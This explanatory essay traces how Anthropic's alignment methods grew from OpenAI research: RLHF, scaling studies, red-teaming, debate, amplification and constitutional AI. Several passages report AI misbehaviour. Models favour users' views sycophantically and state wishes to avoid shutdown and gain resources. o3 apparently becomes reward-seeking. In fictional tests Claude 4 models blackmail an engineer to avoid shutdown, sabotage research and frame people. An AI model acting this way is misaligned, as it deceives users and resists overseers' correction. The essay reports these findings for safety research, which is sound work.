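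Honesty improved less convincingly. Workers often chose replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which the researchers called one of the simplest lies to expose. In one test, the preference model scored a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback stops working once errors become too subtle for people to catch, and they did not expect it to be the best way to make models honest.

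### What did Anthropic inherit, and what did it add?

| Paper | Task | Largest model trained | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari games | No language model | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Writing style and summaries | 774 million parameters | Up to 60,000 per task |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 |
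| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Open-ended conversation | 52 billion parameters | About 162,000 |

Anthropic's early methods for training from human feedback closely followed OpenAI's. Askell and colleagues took their preference loss from the 2017 paper, and Bai and colleagues wrote that they followed the approach of the summary project. Bai and colleagues used the same penalized reward, though with β at only 0.001, and suspected they might not need the penalty at all. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, came from John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI.

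They also used the preference score directly as the reward because earlier researchers had. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to do this, and that punishing very bad answers more heavily might work better.

The two groups stayed in contact after the split. Paul Christiano discussed the first Anthropic paper with its authors, and Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, both then at OpenAI, commented on a draft. Kaplan had earlier commented on OpenAI's 2019 paper.

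Weekly updating had precedents, although Bai and colleagues listed it among their differences from InstructGPT. The 2017 experiments had already shown that feedback must continue during training. Ziegler's team had recommended collecting feedback in repeated batches after struggling with a continuous stream, and the summary project had done so. Anthropic's contribution was to make the cycle work for open-ended conversation with a much larger model.

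The main additions came from the change of task from summarization to general assistance. Developers of a summarizer, which has only one task, had no reason to study how helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but developers of a general assistant must decide how it should handle dangerous requests. That decision led to the red-teaming data, the search for a balance between the two goals, and the problem of evasive answers. Context distillation and the practice data from public websites were also new, but they served the same project.

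OpenAI was moving towards general instruction-following at about the same time, so the broader task was probably a natural next step once models could attempt almost anything. Anthropic went further on harmlessness, while OpenAI tested its methods on a larger model with requests from real customers. The two groups differed more in emphasis than in method, as one would expect given that they had recently worked together at OpenAI.

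### Human feedback in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers still use human comparisons to shape how assistants answer, but AI feedback has replaced some human judging. Much recent reinforcement learning also uses tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass tests. These are binary tasks in Askell's sense, and developers can reward success without a preference model.

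The method still depends on what people can judge. A preference model learns nothing about errors that people fail to notice, and new comparisons don't help if the people making them miss the same errors. Stiennon and colleagues raised this problem at OpenAI in 2020 and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate answers quickly and accurately. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had described their experiments as a step towards such methods, including debates between models, which require people and models to communicate in ordinary language. Scalable oversight was therefore already an aim of OpenAI's human-feedback research before the split.

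## How were scaling studies turned on alignment questions?

At OpenAI, the founders' group had mainly measured how loss falls as models grow. At Anthropic, they and their new colleagues also measured how honest, biased and easily provoked the models were at different sizes. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that work on capabilities was the central pillar, with a "helix of safety research" around it that included scaling studies to predict which properties would emerge at which sizes.

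Much as before, researchers trained several models in the same way at different sizes, measured something in each and looked for a trend. But pretraining doesn't directly improve honesty or harmlessness the way it directly reduces loss, so no one could be sure in advance whether larger models would be better or worse in these respects.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers can predict a large model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. Danny Hernandez and Jack Clark co-wrote the paper partly for policymakers, continuing their efforts at OpenAI to measure AI progress for governments.

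Their main example, like Dario Amodei's, was three-digit addition. The table lists the scores of GPT-3 models alongside the loss that the 2020 scaling law gives for each size.

| Parameters | Loss from the 2020 formula | Sums right | Implied chance of getting each digit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 6 billion | 2.07 | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 1.95 | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 80% | 93% |

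The losses are approximate because the formula assumes unlimited training text. The last column is the cube root of the score, assuming that each answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently.

Between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the loss falls by 18% while the score on sums rises tenfold. If one token in a million were a digit in the answer to a sum, raising accuracy from under 1% to 80% would lower the overall loss by less than two millionths. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

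They found similar jumps in other companies' models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A Google model's success rate at writing programs rose from 6% to 13% when its size doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase. These abilities are harmless, but a dangerous one might appear in the same way, and tests on smaller models would not reveal it beforehand.

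### Does the choice of metric create the jumps?

A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called such jumps emergent abilities. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that no one could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these abilities were a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring, like that of the addition test. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains more generally that if a model's underlying skill is *x* and the score is *x* to the power *n*, scores from a few widely spaced models will seem to jump suddenly. In the addition table *n* is 3, and the chance per digit roughly doubles where the score rises tenfold. When Schaeffer and his co-authors switched to smoother metrics, such as the probability a model gives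 to each correct token, many of the jumps disappeared.

One reply is that a smooth metric may measure the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gives an example using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Suppose each question has four options, all equally likely to be correct. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average error of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% has an error of 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Gradual improvement in the score can therefore hide the point at which a model begins to tell right answers from wrong ones.

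Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their abilities with their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, the models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, then improved, even on continuous metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation where they remain.

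In a third explanation, summarized in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and skill at learning from examples in the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The objection probably explains much of the arithmetic case and less of some others. It also helps forecasting, because a developer worried about a particular ability can look for a smooth measure of it and follow the trend in small models. But this works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues had given an example of an ability that nobody had thought to test. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss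 any topic.

### Do larger models know what they know?

Anthropic's first definition of honesty included calibration, which means that a model is right as often as its confidence implies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested calibration in models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Jared Kaplan was the senior author.

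Researchers gave language models of different sizes multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. If average confidence was 80% and 70% of the predictions were correct, the error was 10 points. The average error fell as models grew, and the largest model was well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made even the largest model much less accurate and worse calibrated.

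The researchers then had a model answer a question, showed it the answer again and asked for the probability that it was true. Larger models gave better estimates, and showing them several of their other attempts at the same question helped. When the researchers kept only the answers a model rated more than 50% likely to be true, accuracy rose, especially for larger models. Models seemed to be improving faster at checking answers than at producing them, which was encouraging for anyone hoping to use AI to supervise AI.

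In the last set of experiments, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. The table shows the chance that the largest model gives a higher score to a question it can answer than to one it can't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
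|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School math problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Models trained on trivia to estimate whether they knew an answer could also do so in other subjects. This skill generally carried over better in larger models, but the estimated probabilities were often far too low. The method can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. Owain Evans, who researches truthfulness in AI, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time by picking at random.

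The study mostly covered models that had only been through pretraining. In a quick check, the researchers found that an assistant trained with RLHF was badly overconfident. They largely fixed this by changing one setting. They raised the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, so a 99% probability for one of two options would become about 86%.

Honesty in Anthropic's sense requires more than calibration, because a model may correctly judge that an answer is probably false and give it anyway. Bai and colleagues had found months earlier that their preference model could score a polished falsehood above an admission of ignorance, so training could reward this behavior.

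### Did harmful behavior grow with size?

Ganguli, Hernandez and their colleagues tested whether language models could predict which defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no one should give a language model. They gave the models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial program they used for comparison.

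The larger models were also more biased. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS was 1.92 times as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included it, though the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did. No one had designed these models to assess defendants, and both the ability and the bias were by-products of training them to predict text.

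Fixed tests like this one can't show how a model holds up against people who are trying to make it misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers for that purpose. Each worker talked to a model without knowing which one it was, chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and finally rated the attack from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size, there were four versions:

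- The plain version had only one sample conversation to show it the format.
- The prompted version had the 14 sample conversations from Anthropic's first alignment paper.
- The rejection-sampling version wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a preference model scored as least harmful.
- The RLHF version had trained against the same kind of preference model.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the trend for the others was flat. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size, but often because they were evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which contradicted Anthropic's earlier results from fixed tests and suggests that prompting a model with a polite example does little against a person who keeps trying.

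This is good evidence that size alone didn't make models safer, but weaker evidence about why RLHF did better. Each assistant had a preference model of its own size, so the largest assistant also had the best preference model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The trend also rests on only three sizes, and about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

Three months later, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022), Ethan Perez, who had worked on the red-teaming study, and his colleagues reported several behaviors that became worse as models got larger. Because people took a long time to write good tests, the researchers had language models write the questions and other models filter them, which produced 154 sets. Crowdworkers who checked the questions agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

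The researchers tested models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters on the sets. The clearest bad trend was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When a short biography of an imaginary user came before a question on politics, philosophy or AI research, larger models more often gave the answer that such a person would favor. On the philosophy and AI questions, the largest models did so more than 90% of the time. Larger models also more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and to keep their current goals.

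More RLHF didn't remove the sycophancy, and it made some other things worse. Models with more of this training stated stronger views on gun rights and immigration and a greater desire not to be shut down. A model might not act on that desire, and may simply be imitating the robots in its training text. Even so, the red-teaming study had found that RLHF made large models harder to provoke, and these results showed that it also made some of their stated goals more worrying.

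### Repeated text and bends in the curve

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studied a case in which the normal scaling trend fails. Of the company's 2022 scaling studies, it is the least directly connected to alignment, but its authors included former members of two OpenAI groups, with Kaplan and Sam McCandlish from the scaling work and Chris Olah from interpretability.

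The researchers trained models on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of the text was new and the other 10% was a small sample repeated many times. Performance suffered most at an intermediate amount of repetition. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when about 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, performing almost as badly as a model with 340 million. Neither a few repeats nor thousands of repeats of a very small sample did much harm. The researchers suspected that at intermediate amounts, the model could just about memorize the sample and used much of its capacity to do so.

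To see what the model had lost, they tested it on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times. When 3% of the training text was repeated at the most damaging rate, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, though their overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. The repetition also disproportionately damaged induction heads, which help with copying. An unexpected bend in a loss curve can therefore be a sign of a specific fault inside a model.

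Developers are running short of good text, so they now have to reuse it more often. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the penalty for repetition is greater for larger models and smaller collections of text, although models still learn something from repeated text.

### Does alignment improve with size?

Recent research gives no single answer on whether larger models are safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents under pressure to meet performance targets and compared larger and smaller models from the same family. Some larger models cheated where the smaller one had behaved well, but in the Qwen3.6 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the larger model was markedly safer. The researchers concluded that "scale does not have a fixed safety direction", because a more capable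 model is better both at gaming a target and at seeing why it shouldn't.

Larger models seem easier to corrupt by further training. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of this effect across 13 models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation, and the smallest models were almost unaffected.

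A second experiment produced misalignment without bad training data. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own responses to prompts containing a harmless cue such as "Excellent". Compliance with harmful requests rose by about 65 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model and fell slightly in the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference arises because the small models were more compliant to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

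Other results are more favorable to large models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found that better reasoning went with less truthfulness in models below a critical size, but that the two improved together above it. Qwen3 models had no such phase, and the researchers attribute this to carefully selected training data. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which also uses the question sets from Perez's team, divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which changes between attempts. In models trained to imitate a mathematical optimizer, greater size reduced bias over long sequences much more than it reduced variance. If assistants behave the same way, the failures of larger models may look more like incoherence than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

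Researchers outside the big companies also have trouble isolating the effect of size, because they usually rely on models that someone else has released, whereas Anthropic trained its 2022 models for such comparisons. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how the number of training examples needed to reach a target changed with size in Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers registered their plans for part of the work in advance. They warn that the models also differ in shape and pretraining, so the trend isn't purely an effect of size. Many of the newest open models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so it's unclear which number to count as their size.

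### From model size to reinforcement learning

Much of the newest research follows a model through reinforcement learning instead of comparing models of different sizes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned each version on invented documents saying that the grader wanted one thing and users or other authorities wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that the training was teaching the model to seek reward for its own sake.

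This may not happen in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained very differently, so the result casts more doubt on how general the effect is than on whether it occurred in o3. OpenAI also reports that its models' scores on a set of beneficial traits rose substantially between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. Those scores reflect everything the company did to improve the behavior of the finished products.

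One proposed explanation for reward-seeking is the variety of the training tasks. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every kind of task, so varied training can favor it over habits that help on only one. *Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy model and finds a kind of scaling law in it. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over, and this threshold is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

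On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team tested it on several kinds of training. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. The team members work at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, so researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic now study this question together.

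*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a tool from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. The Price equation describes how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, for a model's answers, it is:

change in the trait's share = Cov(*w*, *z*)

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. The average of *w* is 1. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much *z* and *w* rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%.

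A trait can spread without earning the reward itself. In the researchers' simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that tended to accompany good actions spread, and traits that tended to accompany poor ones declined. A trait that appeared in no actions could not spread, however closely it was tied to reward.

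## Where did constitution-based training come from?

OpenAI had published nothing like constitutional AI when Anthropic's founders left. In this method, people write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to correct its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's staff developed the method in the company's first two years. But Dario Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI had already written two papers, in 2018, on how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems.

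### Debate and amplification

Human feedback fails on questions that people can't judge without help, such as whether an economic policy will work. The 2018 papers describe two ways AI systems could provide that help.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. If someone asks where to go on vacation, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a fact they might have missed. The systems pursue only the point they still disagree about, so the debate stays short. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

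The researchers used prime numbers to show how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below about a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore false, and her opponent, Bob, identifies it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with modest memory, even if solving it directly would take an enormous amount of time.

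The paper's one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and involved no language and no people. A judging program shown six random pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole picture, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The researchers worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to understand the arguments, but this experiment couldn't test either possibility.

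*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the model being trained, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. At first it learns only what the person could have answered alone. Each round of training makes the copies more useful, so the person and the copies together stay a little ahead of the model.

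They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the experiments didn't test whether people can break up real problems this way.

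Of the four people who wrote these papers, only Amodei joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving continued the debate research at DeepMind. The original theory could require an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an impossibly large number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that need far fewer steps, even when the dishonest debater can use vastly more computation. Researchers still study debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

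### One of Anthropic's first research ideas

Askell and colleagues cited both 2018 papers in Anthropic's first alignment paper. They noted that some proposals for aligning more advanced AI, in which models "train or evaluate each other", may depend for their success on how good preference models are. Anthropic's staff therefore knew the earlier work and saw their research on preference models as relevant to it.

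In the conversation Anthropic published, one founder remembered constitutional AI as one of the company's first big research ideas. As that founder recalled, Jared Kaplan had said they would write a constitution for a language model and it would change all of the model's behavior, which sounded "incredibly crazy at the time". Another founder, apparently Kaplan, replied that he and Amodei had talked about the idea "for a while". He didn't say when those talks began, so they may have started at OpenAI.

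He recalled that the first versions were quite complicated. The founders simplified them by using language models' skill at multiple-choice exams. They could show a model two answers and a principle, and ask which answer fitted the principle better. Another founder connected this to Amodei's "big blob of compute" memo. In his view, a model will learn almost anything if developers can give it data and a clear target, such as a written principle.

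*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, similarly credits Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Amanda Askell and Saurav Kadavath. Bai then designed and ran most of the experiments. Kaplan and Askell had come from OpenAI, but Bai and Kadavath had written none of its main papers in this area. The acknowledgments thank Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both 2018 papers, for discussions.

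### How constitutional AI works

The process starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it will help with almost anything, including writing a fake doctor's note to get a user a week off work.

1. The model writes a draft, a convincing note with an invented clinic and diagnosis.
2. The training software picks one of 16 principles at random, such as an instruction to point out any help with illegal activity. The model writes a critique of its own draft, explaining that the note is a forgery and that the user could lose the job.
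3. A second instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision declines to forge a note and offers to help the user ask for unpaid leave. The software repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions, picking a principle each time.
4. The researchers discard the draft, the critiques and the instructions, and keep the request with each revised answer. They fine-tune a pretrained model on many such pairs, so that it learns to give the better kind of answer at once.
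5. The fine-tuned model receives the request again and writes two answers. Answer A refuses and scolds the user for dishonesty. Answer B refuses, briefly explains the risk and offers to help with the leave request.
6. Another language model, the feedback model, sees both answers as a multiple-choice question. This time the principle says to choose the less harmful answer but to avoid preachy ones. The feedback model gives B a probability of 80% and A 20%.
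7. The researchers train a preference model on many such judgments, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning against this preference model then teaches the fine-tuned model to write more like B.

In the last three steps, AI judgments replace the human judgments of harmlessness in ordinary RLHF. The preference model learns from the feedback model's probability, not just from its choice. If *p* is the probability given to B, the loss is:

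loss = −*p* × log P(B preferred) − (1 − *p*) × log P(A preferred)

The loss is lowest when B scores higher than A by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). When *p* is 80%, the ideal gap is 1.39 points, and at 99% it is 4.6. If the researchers had recorded only that B won, the loss would have kept falling however large the gap became. They found that training on the probabilities worked much better.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, and its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the ideal gap below about 0.41 points. Without this limit, the assistants learned to give more extreme answers.

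| Training material | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | People |
| More requests of the same kind | 140,335 | A language model |
| Judgments of which answer is less harmful | 182,831 | A language model |
| Requests for ordinary help | 135,296 | People |
| Judgments of which answer is more helpful | 135,296 | People |

The reinforcement learning also used nearly a million more requests written by a model. People still wrote the principles, the sample critiques and many of the requests, and their choices had trained the initial helpful model. Bai and colleagues dropped human labels only for harmlessness. They expected that developers could eventually drop the helpfulness labels too, but didn't test this.

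### How well did it work?

Crowdworkers compared answers from 24 versions of the models in conversation, picking the more helpful answer in 10,274 comparisons and the less harmful one in another 8,135. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained only with human feedback, and they were almost never evasive. When a user asked how to get rid of homeless people, the older assistant said it wouldn't respond, while the new one objected to the wording and discussed affordable housing and addiction treatment.

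However, the test gave the new method an advantage. The researchers told the workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose choices trained the older assistants had not received this instruction and had often rewarded evasiveness. New human judgments under the clearer instruction might have closed part of the gap.

Some parts of the method mattered less than one might expect. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed little. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. Large models had apparently already learned roughly what people consider harmful, and mainly had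 to be prompted to apply it.

The wording of the principles affected the assistants' tone. With too much training, the assistants became harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valued" to their answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and this seemed to help. They had chosen the principles informally. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that sounded more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say.

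Bai and colleagues also warned that developers who need less human feedback may release systems that few people have observed closely. The same method could train a model to follow harmful principles.

### Did it descend from OpenAI's research?

The first half of constitutional AI closely resembles amplification. In both, a model produces a better answer with help than it could alone, then learns to produce that answer without the help. In amplification the help comes from a person who splits up the question, while in constitutional AI it comes from a written instruction to criticize and revise the answer. Constitutional AI resembles debate less, because it has no opponent trying to expose a false answer.

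The methods also had different purposes. Debate and amplification were meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided, while Constitutional AI mainly saved labor on judgments that most people could already make, such as recognizing that a fake doctor's note is a bad idea. Its creators hoped that AI supervision would eventually work for systems more capable than people. They said the supervising model would have to keep up with the system it supervises and stay aligned itself.

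Bai and colleagues cited both 2018 papers as proposals for this kind of supervision, but they considered recent work on self-critique closer to their own method. That work included a 2022 paper by William Saunders, Jeff Wu, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI's remaining researchers were therefore working on similar methods after the split.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is a useful check on how much of the method the founders could have brought with them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), published three months before the constitutional AI paper, described how Sparrow was trained with 23 written rules. The rules prohibited, for example, offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings. People tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained a model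 to predict these judgments and used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for following the rules and for giving answers that people preferred. People got it to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of conversations.

| Method | Year | Source of the standard | Who judges the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2018 | The human judge | A person who has heard both AI systems |
| Amplification | 2018 | The person who splits the question | A person who combines answers from copies of the model |
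| Sparrow | 2022 | 23 written rules | People, one rule at a time, and by overall preference |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 16 written principles at each stage | A model for harmlessness and people for helpfulness |

Google had also collected ratings on individual rules for its LaMDA chatbot, so using written rules was not unique to Anthropic, and there is little reason to trace the practice to OpenAI. Anthropic's distinctive step was to let a model apply the rules.

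DeepMind's researchers had some of the same influences. Irving, the first author of the debate paper, was one of Sparrow's supervisors, and his team suggested debate as a future aid for Sparrow's human raters. They also borrowed Askell's three criteria, but used "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods didn't address honesty directly. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic commented on a draft of the Sparrow paper, and Maja Trebacz, who had worked on Sparrow, commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper.

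Researchers at all three companies were exchanging ideas, so a resemblance to OpenAI's earlier work doesn't prove that the founders brought the method with them. The best-supported account is that the basic training procedure and the aim of using AI to supervise AI both came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's staff worked out how to replace human judgments with a model's judgments based on written principles.

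### Anthropic's published constitutions

In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, common practices for keeping online services safe, and DeepMind's Sparrow rules. The constitution also drew on Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said the document was "neither finalized nor is it likely the best it can be."

The constitution raised the question of who should choose a chatbot's principles. Kaplan told VentureBeat that the company picked principles like the UN's because they "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way". The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants could vote on existing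 rules or add their own.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic replaced the 2023 list with a detailed document, written for Claude, about what Claude is, how it should behave and which values it should have. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the constitution to write training material, including documents that help a model understand it and conversations in which it might be relevant. Claude also ranks possible answers, as the feedback model did in 2022. Anthropic says it explains its principles to Claude because a model that understands them should be able to apply them to situations nobody foresaw.

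The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the new document as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, a tendency already visible in 2023. In traffic law, a speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. A standard covers more cases but leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it, in this case Claude.

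In the Sparrow experiments, raters agreed with one another more when they judged conversations against specific rules than against one broad rule about harm (0.53 versus 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But people probing the broad rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

### Does the training generalize?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that learns the reasons behind good behavior also behaves well in unfamiliar situations. The team included Askell, Chris Olah and Leike, all formerly of OpenAI.

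The research began after Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training had left a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the models had tools and acted on their own. In this unfamiliar setting, they seemed to fall back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

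They trained Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows the average over the three tests.

| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
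| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the best evidence that the training generalizes, because the model was trained only on giving advice in chats, yet it behaved better when it had to act on its own. The constitution played a large part in this. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the relevant section of the constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%, little better than with no further training.

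They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

However, training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehavior in the tests without reducing it in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Judged only by the original tests, Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed much safer than it was.

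The models also gave different answers when researchers asked what "you" believe instead of what Claude believes. Even Opus 4.5 did this, so the training had not made the model identify fully with the character in the constitution.

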